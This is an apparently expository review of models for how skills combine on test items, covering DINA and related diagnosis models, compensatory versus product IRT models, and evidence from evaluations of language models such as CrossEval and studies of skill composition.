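The Wald test is the usual way to check whether the general model's estimates depart from a simpler rule by more than chance would explain. Suppose the estimated chances of success on a two-skill item are 0.20 with neither skill, 0.42 with either one alone and 0.90 with both. The additive rule requires the interaction to be zero, but the estimate is 0.90 − 0.42 − 0.42 + 0.20 = 0.26. If its standard error is 0.10, the Wald statistic is (0.26/0.10)², or about 6.8. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects the additive rule. Testing DINA on the same item involves two restrictions, because having either skill alone must be no better than having neither.

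The Wald test is much less reliable when items are poor. Sorrel and colleagues simulated tests with a known rule and measured item quality as the gap in success rate between people with all the required skills and people with none. The Wald test should have rejected the true rule 5% of the time, but it did so 8% of the time when the gap was 0.8, 29% when it was 0.6 and 51% when it was 0.4. Even after they corrected for these false rejections, the Wald test rejected a wrongly assumed DINA rule only 48% of the time with the poorest items, compared with 100% with the best. Tatsuoka's fraction items have an average gap of 0.80, but Sorrel and colleagues report gaps of around 0.40 in applications outside education.

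Some of these errors specifically disfavour the conjunctive rule. *Evaluating the Wald Test for Item‐Level Comparison of Saturated and Reduced Models* found that with small samples and items that require many skills, the test can reject DINA and DINO too often when they are true, while its error rate for the additive model stays closer to the intended level.

Researchers also compare models across a whole test with fit indices. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) takes the deviance, a measure of how badly a model fits the answers, and adds 2 for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead adds the natural logarithm of the sample size for each parameter, which is about 7 for 1,130 pupils. Lower values are better on both. Both criteria penalize extra parameters because a more flexible model always fits the existing data at least as well, even if it would predict new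 answers worse.

### What the comparisons found

The less strict rules have mostly done better on large general exams. Yamaguchi and Okada fitted the models to a 2007 international mathematics test for fourth graders in seven countries. In every country, the best model by BIC had main effects but no interactions. The reduced unified and linear logistic models are both of this type, each on its own scale. *Construction of Learning Pathways and Learning Progressions for High School English Reading* reports a similar comparison for 361,967 Chinese students who took an English exam. The table gives the AIC values, which are comparable only within a column.

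| Model | Mathematics, US pupils | English reading, Chinese students |
|---|---|---|
| DINA | 21,274 | 7,810,318 |
| DINO | 21,345 | 7,849,101 |
| Additive | 18,840 | 7,742,702 |
| Linear logistic | 19,278 | 7,740,787 |
| Reduced unified | 18,774 | 7,747,149 |
| General model | 18,907 | 7,738,164 |

In the reading exam, 14 items required more than one skill. The Wald test rejected every simple rule for ten of them. It selected the linear logistic model for two and the reduced unified model for two, and never selected DINA or DINO. With so many students, though, the test can detect departures too small to matter in practice.

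The mathematics result is also less decisive than the gap in AIC suggests. The US sample had only 1,130 pupils, but 15 skills allow 32,768 profiles. A more direct check is how closely each model reproduced the correlations between items. DINA did about as well as the reduced unified model, with typical errors of 0.077 and 0.081, while a model with one continuous ability did better, with an error of 0.042. Yamaguchi and Okada expected continuous models to do better on this check and relied on AIC and BIC instead. They also assumed that every item in a country followed the same rule.

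Smaller studies have also supported less strict rules. Dong and colleagues gave 500 Chinese university students a listening test and rejected DINA and DINO for the test as a whole. They found the additive, linear logistic and reduced unified models about equally acceptable, so the data didn't settle how much compensation took place. For a questionnaire on mental health symptoms, *A Tutorial on Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling for Characterizing Mental Health Symptom Profiles* selected one of these three models for all five items that drew on more than one attribute.

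DINA has done better on narrower tests. Yamaguchi and Okada cite an earlier comparison in which DINA was the best-fitting model for a test of subtracting mixed numbers. *The Development of a Multidimensional Diagnostic Assessment With Learning Tools* describes a test of mentally rotating three-dimensional objects, and DINA had the best AIC and BIC in three of its four modules. In physics, *Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024) found no need for G-DINA. Le, Nissen and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic*, used 24,394 sets of answers to three physics tests and reported that DINA fitted two of the tests well and the third marginally. But that doesn't show that a less strict rule would have fitted worse. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026) switched to G-DINA for one of the same tests because its researchers considered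 DINA too restrictive.

A fixed procedure, in which each step depends on the one before, would plausibly look more conjunctive than a reading exam, where a student who doesn't know a word can often work it out from the rest of the passage. The comparisons loosely fit that explanation, but the studies also differ in who chose the skills and how well the items isolate them.

*Cognitive diagnostic modelling in healthcare professions education* suggests a different reason for choosing DINA, which is that its simplicity may suit examiners who want to be sure that a candidate has every required competency. Choosing it for that reason would be risky, because if candidates can pass an item without one of the skills, DINA will count a correct answer as evidence of a skill they may not have. Examiners can instead estimate each candidate's profile with whichever model best describes the answers, and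 then fail anyone whose profile lacks a required competency.

### When the Q-matrix is wrong

All of these results depend on the Q-matrix, which experts usually write by hand and can easily get wrong. *Curriculum Brain* (Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj, 2026) describes writing it by hand as the main obstacle to using the models at scale.

Suppose the example item requires three skills but the Q-matrix lists only two. If half of the people with both listed skills lack the third, those with both will succeed 55% of the time instead of 90%, and the model will estimate a slip of 0.45 instead of 0.1. People who lack a listed skill still succeed 20% of the time, so the item looks conjunctive but unreliable. *Examining DIF in the Context of CDMs When the Q-Matrix Is Misspecified* reports that such errors have led models to misclassify entire groups of people, although the groups were small enough that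 overall accuracy fell only slightly.

Listing a skill that the item doesn't require, by contrast, raises the estimated guess parameter. People who lack only that skill still succeed 90% of the time, but the model counts them among those who should fail. If they make up 30% of that group, the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.41. *Applying GenAI to Optimize Q-Matrix Construction for Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment* states that extra skills make guessing look rarer, but the DINA formula doesn't support that when the profiles are known. In G-DINA, the same mistake makes the required skills appear to compensate for the extra one.

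A conjunctive item can also look compensatory when the listed skills are too broad. An early version of the physics diagnosis by Le and colleagues had four skills, including algebra and "visualization", which covered both reading graphs of motion and interpreting diagrams of forces. An item might strictly require two narrower skills, reading a graph and rearranging an equation, while the Q-matrix lists visualization and algebra. Suppose that 80% of people who have mastered a broad skill have the narrow skill within it, compared with 40% of those who haven't, and that the two pairs of broad and narrow skills are independent of each other.

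| Broad skills mastered | Share with both narrow skills | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 64% | 65% |
| One | 32% | 42% |
| Neither | 16% | 31% |

The last column resembles the reduced unified model, with apparent partial credit for mastering one broad skill, only because it mixes people who have both narrow skills with people who don't. Anyone who lacks either narrow skill succeeds at most 20% of the time.

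Skills can also appear to compensate for one another when a problem can be solved in more than one way. If one method requires skills 1 and 2, and another requires skills 1 and 3, skill 3 will appear to make up for skill 2 in the pooled answers, although each method is strictly conjunctive. *Model Evaluation and Multiple Strategies in Cognitive Diagnosis*, by de la Torre and Douglas, extends DINA to allow for several strategies and applies the extended model to the fraction data. The distinction matters to someone who wants to block success by removing a skill, because removing skill 2 would stop only the people who know no other method.

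Defining skills more narrowly reduces this problem. Le and colleagues replaced their four broad skills with 14 specific learning objectives, but they note that estimates and classifications generally become less accurate as the number of skills grows. Most applications use three to eight skills.

Researchers can also use the answers to correct the Q-matrix or learn it from scratch. *Learning Item-Attribute Relationship in Q-Matrix Based Diagnostic Classification Models* (2011) proves that this is possible under certain conditions for DINA and DINO. However, the method takes the combination rule as given. Le and colleagues revised their Q-matrix according to how well DINA fitted until it stopped changing, so the good fit they report partly results from this process. A more convincing test of the rule would use a Q-matrix that was not chosen for how well DINA fitted, and would include some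 items that require only one skill each. The Q-matrix for the mathematics test lacked single-skill items for some skills. The problem is likely to grow as researchers apply DINA to language models. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) applied it to 2,765 of them in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*.

### Whether mastery is all or nothing

One objection to these models is that people usually have a skill only in part. A pupil may reliably find common denominators for halves and quarters but not for sevenths. *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* addresses this by allowing partial mastery. De la Torre, in *The generalized cognitive diagnosis model framework for polytomous attributes*, argues that three or more levels, such as none, basic and advanced, are more useful for teaching than two.

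Treating a gradual skill as either mastered or not can also distort the estimated rule. Some people classified as lacking the skill will have most of it and will sometimes succeed on items that require it. Their successes look as if their other skills had compensated for the missing one.

Still, coarse classes may be enough for diagnosis. Rupp and Templin describe these models as a way to classify people on several dimensions, and a teacher choosing the next lesson may need little more than that. In the Chinese reading exam, three students with the same total score had different strengths, so the same extra lesson wouldn't have suited all of them. The seven skills in that study allowed 128 profiles, but 17 of them covered 97% of the students.

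Two classes work less well for tracking how close someone is to mastery. With a cutoff of 60, if System A's developer raised its weakest score from 10 to 55, its profile would still be 1, 1, 0, and DINA would predict the same 20% chance of success on an item that requires all three skills. Five more points would raise the prediction to 90%.

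## Models in which skills vary by degree

Item response theory avoids such jumps by treating ability as a quantity that can take any value. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a person with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

This is Epoch AI's formula for benchmark scores with the slope fixed at 1, though many versions keep the slope as a parameter. A person whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of success, compared with 27% for a person one unit below it. Researchers usually scale abilities to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

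### Adding abilities or multiplying chances

An item that draws on two skills needs an ability for each, θ_1 and θ_2. The additive model, which is compensatory, adds the weighted abilities before converting the sum to a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a_1 θ_1 + a_2 θ_2 − d)))

Here a_1 and a_2 are the weights and d is a single difficulty for the whole item. The product model gives each skill its own difficulty, works out a separate chance of success for each skill and multiplies the chances:

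P = P_1 × P_2, where P_k = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_k (θ_k − b_k)))

Sympson proposed this form in 1978. In 1980, Whitely (who later published as Embretson) proposed a version with all slopes fixed at 1. *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) gives the example of solving x/5 + 3/10 = 2x, which takes skill with both fractions and equations.

Suppose one person has abilities of 2 and −1 and another has 0.5 and 0.5. With slopes of 1 and difficulties of 0, the models predict these chances of success:

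| Abilities | Additive model | Product model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and −1 | 0.73 | 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.24 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.39 |

Both pairs of abilities add up to 1, so the additive model can't distinguish the two people. The product model favours the even profile and gives both people a lower chance, because each now has two ways to fail. Easier items can offset this drop. If both difficulties were −1.27, the person with the even profile would have a 0.73 chance under the product model too, and the other person would have 0.55. That difference is a fairer measure of how much the rule matters here.

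The product can't exceed its smallest factor, so with the original difficulties, a person whose second ability is −1 succeeds at most 27% of the time, however high the first ability is. Some compensation is possible below that limit. If the second ability fell from −1 to −1.1, the first would have to rise from 2 to about 2.9 to keep the chance of success at 24%. If the second fell below about −1.17, no rise in the first would be enough. That is why *Partially-compensatory multi-dimensional IRT models* (DeMars, 2016) and *The impact of ignoring the partially compensatory relation between ability dimensions* (Buchholz and Hartig, 2018) call the product model partially compensatory, although most writers call it noncompensatory.

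### Why the product model is harder to estimate

With two skills, the product model has four numbers to estimate for each item, while the additive model has three. With many skills, the product model has nearly twice as many as the additive model, and *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018) describes the increase as a doubling.

A wrong answer also doesn't show which skill caused the error. Suppose an average person has a 0.5 chance on the first skill and 0.8 on the second for one item, and the reverse for another. The average person succeeds 40% of the time on both items, and only people with unequal abilities have different chances of success on the two. With slopes of 1, a person with an ability of 1 on the first skill and −1 on the second would succeed on the first item 44% of the time and on the second item 25% of the time.

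Bolt and Lall (2003) fitted Whitely's version of the product model in *Estimation of Compensatory and Noncompensatory Multidimensional Item Response Models*. *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (Tamano and Mochihashi, 2026) reports that they needed many samples and still got less precise estimates than with the additive model. DeMars simulated answers from a product model and found large errors in the estimates for some items, but the additive model recovered people's abilities from those answers about as well as the product model did. Results like this help explain why the product model is rarely used in practice.

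### Telling the two models apart

Spray, Davey and colleagues (1990), in *Comparison of Two Logistic Multidimensional Item Response Theory Models*, asked whether test results can show which model produced them. They designed a 20-item test under the additive model, then searched for the product-model items that would give 2,000 simulated people chances of success closest to those on the additive items. For each total score, the share of people who got it differed by at most 1.5 percentage points between the two models.

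They also calculated how many total scores a researcher would need from each model to have a 95% chance of detecting a difference at the 1% significance level.

| Correlation between the two abilities | Scores needed from each model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,678 |
| 0.25 | 3,242 |
| 0.50 | 7,466 |
| 0.75 | 15,311 |

The number rises because the models differ most for people with uneven abilities, and such people become rarer as the correlation between abilities rises. If two abilities are normally distributed and uncorrelated, about one person in 20 is at least one standard deviation above average on one and at least one standard deviation below average on the other. At a correlation of 0.75, only about one in 2,400 is.

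Answers to individual items carry more information than totals, though not much more. Spray and colleagues imagined an ideal observer with all the relevant information who had to say which model had produced an answer. The observer would be right at most 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also tested a general formula that contains both models:

P = e^(f_1 + f_2) / (1 + e^(f_1 + f_2) + μ(e^(f_1) + e^(f_2)))

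Each f_k is a_k(θ_k − b_k). Setting μ to 0 gives the additive model, and setting it to 1 gives the product model. For the person with abilities of 2 and −1, a μ of 0.5 gives a 0.36 chance of a correct answer, compared with 0.73 under the additive model and 0.24 under the product model. Estimates of μ from the simulated answers of 2,000 people were close to the true value but became less accurate as the correlation rose. Spray and colleagues concluded that the differences were real but too small to matter in practice.

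That conclusion holds for averages over a population, but it can be badly wrong for individuals. Buchholz and Hartig fitted the additive model to answers simulated from a partially compensatory model. The effect on scores was negligible when abilities were normally distributed. When abilities were uniformly distributed, which produces more uneven profiles, the additive model greatly underestimated a person's high ability if their other ability was low.

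Tamano and colleagues explained why, using a million simulated learners with two uncorrelated skills. Of the 120 problems, 100 required both skills. For learners in the top quarter on one skill and the bottom quarter on the other, the additive model underestimated the stronger skill by about 0.4 standard deviations. The model predicts that the stronger skill will compensate for the weaker one on problems that these learners fail, so fitting it to those failures lowers the estimate of the stronger skill. For learners in the top quarter on both skills, the error was about 0.05 standard deviations. Correlation between the skills makes uneven learners rarer, but the model still underestimates each one's stronger skill.

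Evaluators usually have only dozens of AI systems to compare, and Zhu's twelve benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.79, so comparing total scores across systems is unlikely to reveal how their skills combine. But using the wrong model does the most harm when a system's skills are uneven. For example, an additive model could substantially underrate a system's skill at finding software flaws because the system kept failing at a different part of the same tasks.

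### A formula with an adjustable setting

A single AI system can answer far more questions than any person would, so evaluators can learn from differences between items instead of differences between test-takers. This is the approach of Measurement Layouts, a family of statistical models that *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) applied to artificial agents. Ordinary item response theory treats an item's difficulty as unknown. In a Measurement Layout, as *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains, the evaluator already knows what each item demands and estimates only the system's capabilities.

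Prunty and colleagues used a Measurement Layout to produce the profiles described earlier. For each capability that an item requires, they calculate a margin, which is the system's capability minus the item's demand. They then combine the K margins, m_1 to m_K, with a soft minimum:

z = α − (1/τ) ln((e^(−τ m_1) + … + e^(−τ m_K)) / K)

The chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The intercept α raises or lowers the chance on every item, and τ controls the amount of compensation. The formula approaches the average of the margins as τ approaches 0, and the smallest margin as τ grows. The table gives the results for a system with margins of 2 and −1 and an intercept of 0.

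| Setting τ | Combined margin | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | −0.02 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.36 | 0.41 |
| 2 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| Infinite (weakest link) | −1.00 | 0.27 |

A system with margins of 0.5 and 0.5 would have a 0.62 chance at every setting.

Prunty and colleagues chose a setting of 1, which is fairly strict when there are two margins. Even an unlimited first margin would raise the chance only from 0.41 to 0.42. But the formula averages over all the required capabilities before taking the logarithm, so one weakness counts for less on an item that requires many. If an item requires six capabilities and a system has five margins of 2 and one of −1, its chance is 0.64. Averaging the margins would give 0.82 and using only the weakest would give 0.27, so the result is closer to the average. The typical item in their tests requires about six of the eight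 capabilities, so their model is less conjunctive than the term "soft minimum" suggests.

### Recovering known profiles

To estimate the demands in such a model, Prunty and colleagues collected questions from 22 existing benchmarks and had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate, from 0 to 5, how much each question demanded of each of 18 capabilities. They dropped two capabilities because the raters' scores for them didn't agree, and merged the other 16 into eight broader ones because questions that demanded one often demanded others. The final battery had 19,535 questions.

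The merging dealt with a problem similar to that of correlated abilities. If every hard item requires all the capabilities at once, a failure doesn't show which one was too low. Another weakness, which the researchers acknowledge for workplace tasks, is that the ratings describe what a task demands of a person, and an AI system may do the task differently. For example, human programmers rely on planning, while a language model may match patterns.

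To test whether the method could recover a known profile, Prunty and colleagues created 20 synthetic agents, simulated their answers to the battery and estimated their capabilities from those answers. They repeated this at five settings, adjusting the intercept to keep the average success rate at 60%. For each capability, they measured recovery as the correlation between the 20 true values and the 20 estimates.

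| Setting τ | Mean recovery over eight capabilities | Worst capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Under averaging, the method did worst on the capabilities that almost every item requires, such as language, because the data rarely isolated their effects. A stricter setting helps with these capabilities because each item then mostly tests whichever capability it stretches furthest. Between settings 0 and 1, recovery of language rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while recovery of instrumental reasoning fell from 0.89 to 0.76. The researchers chose 1 as the best compromise.

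The evidence for 1 over neighbouring settings is weak. With only 20 agents, a correlation of 0.76 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.48 to 0.90. The comparison between settings is somewhat more precise than this interval suggests, because every setting uses the same 20 agents, but differences of a few hundredths don't mean much.

A more serious limitation is that the simulation used the same rule to generate the answers and to interpret them. At setting 1, the simulated agents did succeed and fail according to the soft minimum with τ = 1. Prunty and colleagues stress that the test therefore shows only that the method can recover profiles if its assumptions are true. The results would have been just as good if strengths fully compensated for weaknesses in real tasks. The improvement from 0.79 to 0.84 means that profiles would be easier to measure if tasks were more conjunctive, but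 it is not evidence that they are.

Two further tests would be more informative. To learn how much using the wrong rule worsens the results, researchers could simulate answers at one setting and fit them at another, as Tamano and colleagues did with the product and additive models. They could also fit each setting to part of the real answers from the six AI systems and see which best predicts the rest.

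The simulations also showed a limit on how well the answers can measure a system's overall capability, because adding one unit to all of its capabilities and subtracting one from the intercept leaves every prediction unchanged. When the researchers estimated a separate intercept for each agent, they recovered the shape of its profile well (a correlation of 0.92) but hardly recovered its overall level (0.12). Giving all the agents the same intercept raised the correlation for overall level to 0.98. The researchers therefore used a shared intercept for the six real systems, whose levels are meaningful only in comparison with one another.

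### Stable rankings and unstable levels

Prunty and colleagues rated how well each system suits 18 work activities by taking a weighted power mean of its capabilities. The weights came from 410 employees, who each chose the five most important capabilities for an activity and divided 100 points among them. The researchers set the exponent p to 0, which gives a geometric mean, and then varied it from −2 to 2.

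This exponent is separate from τ but closely related to it. If each margin is converted from a logarithm to a ratio of capability to demand, the soft minimum is the logarithm of a power mean with p = −τ. Setting τ = 1 therefore corresponds to a harmonic mean, and the suitability scores use a more compensatory rule than the model that produced the profiles.

Varying p left Gemini 3.1 Pro in first place for 17 of the 18 activities. The exception was administrative work, where it lost the lead only at p = 2, a setting that lets a few outstanding strengths dominate the score.

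The levels are far less stable, as a simpler calculation from the published profiles shows. The table weights all eight capabilities equally instead of using the employees' weights, and all its values are on the profiles' logarithmic scale.

| System | Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) | Lowest capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.84 | 3.70 | 1.98 | 0.27 |
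| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.67 | 3.38 | 1.79 | 0.11 |
| o4-mini | 4.50 | 2.88 | 1.58 | −0.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.23 | 2.79 | 1.33 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 nano | 4.42 | 2.75 | 1.31 | −0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.26 | 2.58 | 1.31 | −0.51 |

Thirteen of the 15 pairs of systems keep the same order in all four columns. But switching from the geometric to the harmonic mean lowers every system's score by 1.3 to 1.7 units, more than the 1.1-unit gap between the best and worst systems on the geometric mean. If an employer required an overall level of 3, all six systems would pass on the arithmetic mean, two on the geometric mean and none on the harmonic mean.

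Rankings stay the same when the rule changes if the profiles have similar shapes. If one system were one unit better than another on every capability, each of these means would put it one unit ahead. The rule would still affect both systems' overall levels, because both profiles would be uneven. Rankings change when profiles cross, as they do for the two people with abilities of 2 and −1 and of 0.5 and 0.5. The ranking is therefore stable partly because these six systems are similar. Adding a system with modest knowledge and good object permanence could easily make the ranking depend on p.

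The weights may also have limited the effect of p. These systems are weakest on object permanence, which employees seldom chose, perhaps because people use it without noticing. A weakness with a small weight has little effect unless p is very low.

A stable ranking may still not be well established. At p = 0, after allowing for uncertainty in both the profiles and the weights, Prunty and colleagues could clearly separate only about six of the 15 pairs. For coding, where the weights came from about 20 employees, they could clearly separate two.

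Prunty and colleagues present the suitability scores as a way to choose candidates for a trial, and the scores suit that purpose because the choice depends mainly on how the candidates rank. Whatever the value of p, the scores can't show whether a system is good enough for a job, because the employees rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the work required. Prunty and colleagues suggest rating workplace tasks on the same 0-to-5 scale they used for the test items, so that evaluators could compare a system's capabilities directly with what a job requires.

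## What tests of language models show about how skills combine

Prunty and colleagues built a combination rule into their simulations, so the results couldn't show which rule real tasks follow. Answers from real models can show this if the test is designed for it. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt in *Law of the Weakest Link* with CrossEval, a benchmark that tests abilities singly and in pairs. All 17 models they compared date from 2024 and are far behind today's.

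### CrossEval

The seven abilities are English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use and long context (working from very long texts). Zhong and colleagues also chose seven common pairs, such as coding with reasoning. Each ability and each pair has 100 prompts, or 1,400 in all. Each prompt has three sample answers, and two experts rated each answer from 1 to 5, which produced 8,400 ratings.

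The 17 models' scores come from GPT-4o, which graded their answers using the experts' ratings as examples. In a check against the experts, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with theirs. The researchers then converted the average ratings to a scale from 1 to 100.

To see which of two abilities held a model back, Zhong and colleagues looked at the 58 cases where a model's scores on the separate abilities differed by more than 3 points. They report that the score on prompts requiring both abilities was below both separate scores in 38 cases, and between them but closer to the lower one in the other 20. (A recount from the published scores gives 37 and 21.) Claude 3 Opus, for example, scored 74.7 on long context and 69.7 on coding, but 58.2 on prompts that required both.

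### Why a low paired score doesn't identify the rule

Suppose a system succeeds 80% of the time on one ability and 60% on another. For tasks that need both, averaging predicts 70% success, the minimum predicts 60%, and the product predicts 48% if the two abilities fail independently. Most of the evidence for the "weakest link" consists of scores lower than those on either ability, which a pure minimum doesn't predict.

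The product allows scores below both components, but it fits some of the CrossEval results very badly. GPT-4o scored 72 on coding, 73 on reasoning and 73 on the two paired, while the product would be about 52. Multiplying these scores also makes little sense because they are average ratings, not success rates. Coding prompts already require some reasoning, so the product counts part of the reasoning twice.

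Harder prompts could explain the low scores even if there is no weakest-link effect. If the system with success rates of 80% and 60% averages its abilities on the log-odds scale, it should succeed on 71% of paired tasks of the same difficulty. If the paired tasks are one unit harder on that scale, the prediction drops to 47%, almost the same as the product of the two rates (48%). Zhong and colleagues gave every set the same mix of easy, medium and hard prompts, but each ability and pair had its own criteria for difficulty, so a "hard" coding prompt may be easier than a "hard" prompt about code in a very long text.

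The published scores show large differences between pairs.

| Pair | Cases | Below both components | Average gap between paired score and weaker ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition and reasoning | 8 | 7 | −6.9 |
| Long context and coding | 11 | 11 | −6.2 |
| Spanish and reasoning | 13 | 8 | −1.0 |
| Spanish and image recognition | 12 | 7 | −0.6 |
| Coding and reasoning | 8 | 4 | −0.3 |
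| Tool use with coding or reasoning | 6 | 0 | +3.4 |

Either the rule differs from pair to pair or the sets of prompts differ in difficulty, and these scores can't separate the two explanations.

The Spanish pairs avoid much of the difficulty problem because their prompts are translations of the English reasoning and image prompts. Spanish was the model's stronger ability in all 25 of these cases, yet the paired scores stayed close to the scores on the original prompts. This is evidence against averaging, but it isn't surprising, because there is no reason to expect fluency in Spanish to make up for weakness in a skill like geometry.

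### Changing one ability at a time

Zhong and colleagues also tried to improve abilities separately in two models, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o wrote each model standing instructions meant to improve reasoning, image recognition or Spanish, and revised them over 100 rounds.

| Change in Claude 3 Haiku's score | Image recognition (weaker) | Reasoning (stronger) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
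| With image instructions | +3.7 | −1.4 | +4.6 |
| With reasoning instructions | −1.0 | +2.9 | −3.5 |

Averaging predicts a gain of about one point in both rows. Taking the minimum predicts a gain of 3.7 points in the first row and a loss of 1.0 in the second, which at least matches the direction of each observed change.

Over the whole study, one ability rose while the other fell in ten of 18 comparisons, and in nine of those ten the paired score moved in the same direction as the weaker ability. This is less evidence than it seems because image recognition was the weaker ability in all ten, and five of them paired it with Spanish, using prompts that were translations of the image prompts. The other five paired it with reasoning, and four of those fit the weakest-link account. In the fifth, image instructions raised Gemini's image score from 56.8 to 63.0 and lowered its reasoning score from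 63.3 to 59.9. The lower of the two scores therefore rose by about 3 points, but the paired score fell by 0.1.

The instructions also didn't isolate the abilities well. The reasoning instructions raised Gemini's reasoning score by 3.5 points and its image recognition score by 5.7. GPT-4o had refined the instructions using results from CrossEval itself, so some of the gains may not carry over to other prompts. The study modestly supports the idea that improving a weak ability helps more, but most of the evidence comes from one ability in two old models.

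### Skills that work alone and fail together

Later studies avoid the problem of mismatched prompts by testing a model on the same steps separately and together. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) counted how often models failed a multi-step problem even though they got every step right separately. The failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but it was no lower with 405 billion parameters than with 70 billion. Models trained for reasoning did not always eliminate these failures either.

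Neither averaging subskill scores nor taking the minimum predicts this, because under either rule a system with every subskill should succeed. A conjunctive rule can still describe the results if combining the steps counts as another required skill, but testing the steps separately would not measure it.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports a more extreme case. The researchers taught small language models simple skills by training short blocks of numbers to place in front of the input, leaving the models themselves unchanged. One block made a model move the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another made it swap neighbouring digits, turning 66473782 into 66747328. The researchers trained each new block separately from the others, then put two in front of the same input.

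Across seven models, average success at combining two skills was at most 7.6% when the model had to give the final answer in a single call. It was between 88% and 100% when the researchers ran the first skill and then ran the second on its output. In the digit tasks, all 27 ordered pairs succeeded significantly less often than the product of their separate success rates predicts, on all four models and in at least two of three repeats. Even the product rule, the strictest of the three, therefore predicted far too much success. For two skills that each work 95% of the time, it predicts about 90%.

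Training a skill alongside its partners helped, but mostly when it was used with those same partners. After this training, the median success rate was 98% on one model and 95% on another. The researchers then replaced each partner with a separately trained block that performed the same operation at least 90% of the time when used alone, and success fell to 13% and 0.5%.

This was an artificial setting with models of at most 7 billion parameters, and people rarely add skills to a model this way. Written instructions worked better in a record-editing task. With the largest model, they came within 10 points of the two-call result for 17 of 29 skill pairs, including 16 of the 18 in which the skills edited different parts of the record.

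The experiment shows that how skills combine doesn't depend only on the task. The same model, using the same two skills, nearly always failed when given one call and nearly always succeeded when given two. An evaluator who doesn't let a model write down intermediate results may therefore find a problem with combining skills that disappears in a product where the model can write them down.

### A direct comparison of two rules

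In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted the additive model and the product model to the same answers, using between one and four abilities. The answers came from 11 openly available language models, which were given 1,040 planning questions of eight kinds, such as which actions are possible now and whether a given situation can ever arise. The language models answered directly or after written reasoning, and in most cases also with files for keeping notes.

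With two abilities, the product model correctly predicted 86.1% of held-out answers, while the additive model and a model with only one ability each predicted 84.7%. The product model also did better on a measure that accounts for how confident each prediction was. Huang and colleagues conclude that planning requires two abilities and that strength in one can't fully make up for weakness in the other.

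But the comparison was unfair to the additive model. Huang and colleagues left out the weights that normally let a question depend more on one ability than on the other, so every question depends on the same sum, θ_1 + θ_2, which is equivalent to a single ability. Unsurprisingly, the two-ability version did hardly any better than the one-ability version. The product model, by contrast, can make a question very easy on one ability, so that the answer depends almost entirely on the other. It may have done better because different questions test different abilities, even if few questions strictly need both.

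The evidence for a second ability is also somewhat mixed. Huang and colleagues report that two abilities gave the best BIC, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily in larger samples. Their published values correspond to a sample size of nine, but with a sample size of 11, the number of language models, the one-ability model would have had the better BIC. The results on held-out answers are a better guide than BIC, and they still favour two abilities. Comparing the aggregation rules, however, would require an additive model with weights.

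### Diagnosis models applied to language models

At least four teams have used cognitive diagnosis to estimate which skills language models have. *From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested financial knowledge with questions based on China's accountancy exam. The DINA study by Liu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, used the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) combined three mathematics benchmarks, and *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined five benchmarks on several subjects.

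The table reports predictive accuracy as AUC, the chance that a model of the data gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Study | Data | Skills | Source of the Q-matrix | AUC | Combination rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and colleagues | 30 models, 210 questions | 70 | Experts | 0.99, on the answers used for fitting | Additive, assumed |
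| Liu and colleagues | 2,765 models, 903 questions | 28 | Similarity of question texts, then revised to fit the answers | None reported for new answers | DINA, assumed |
| Zhang and colleagues | 41 models, three benchmarks | 35 | Language model, with expert checks | 0.80–0.89 on new questions, 0.77–0.86 on other benchmarks | Neural network, no rival rules tested |
| Arda and colleagues | 3,811 models, 9,523 questions | 100 | Language model | 0.82 on familiar questions, 0.72 on new ones | Neural network, no rival rules tested |

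None of the four studies compared a conjunctive rule with a compensatory one. Kuang and colleagues write that a correct answer reflects having all the skills a question requires, but their formula lets strengths offset weaknesses. It multiplies a model's strength in each hidden skill by the question's need for that skill and adds up the results. The formula correctly reproduced 94% of the answers, compared with 71% and 75% for two other methods. But the researchers had fitted it to those same answers, so the 94% is little evidence of how well it would predict answers to new questions.

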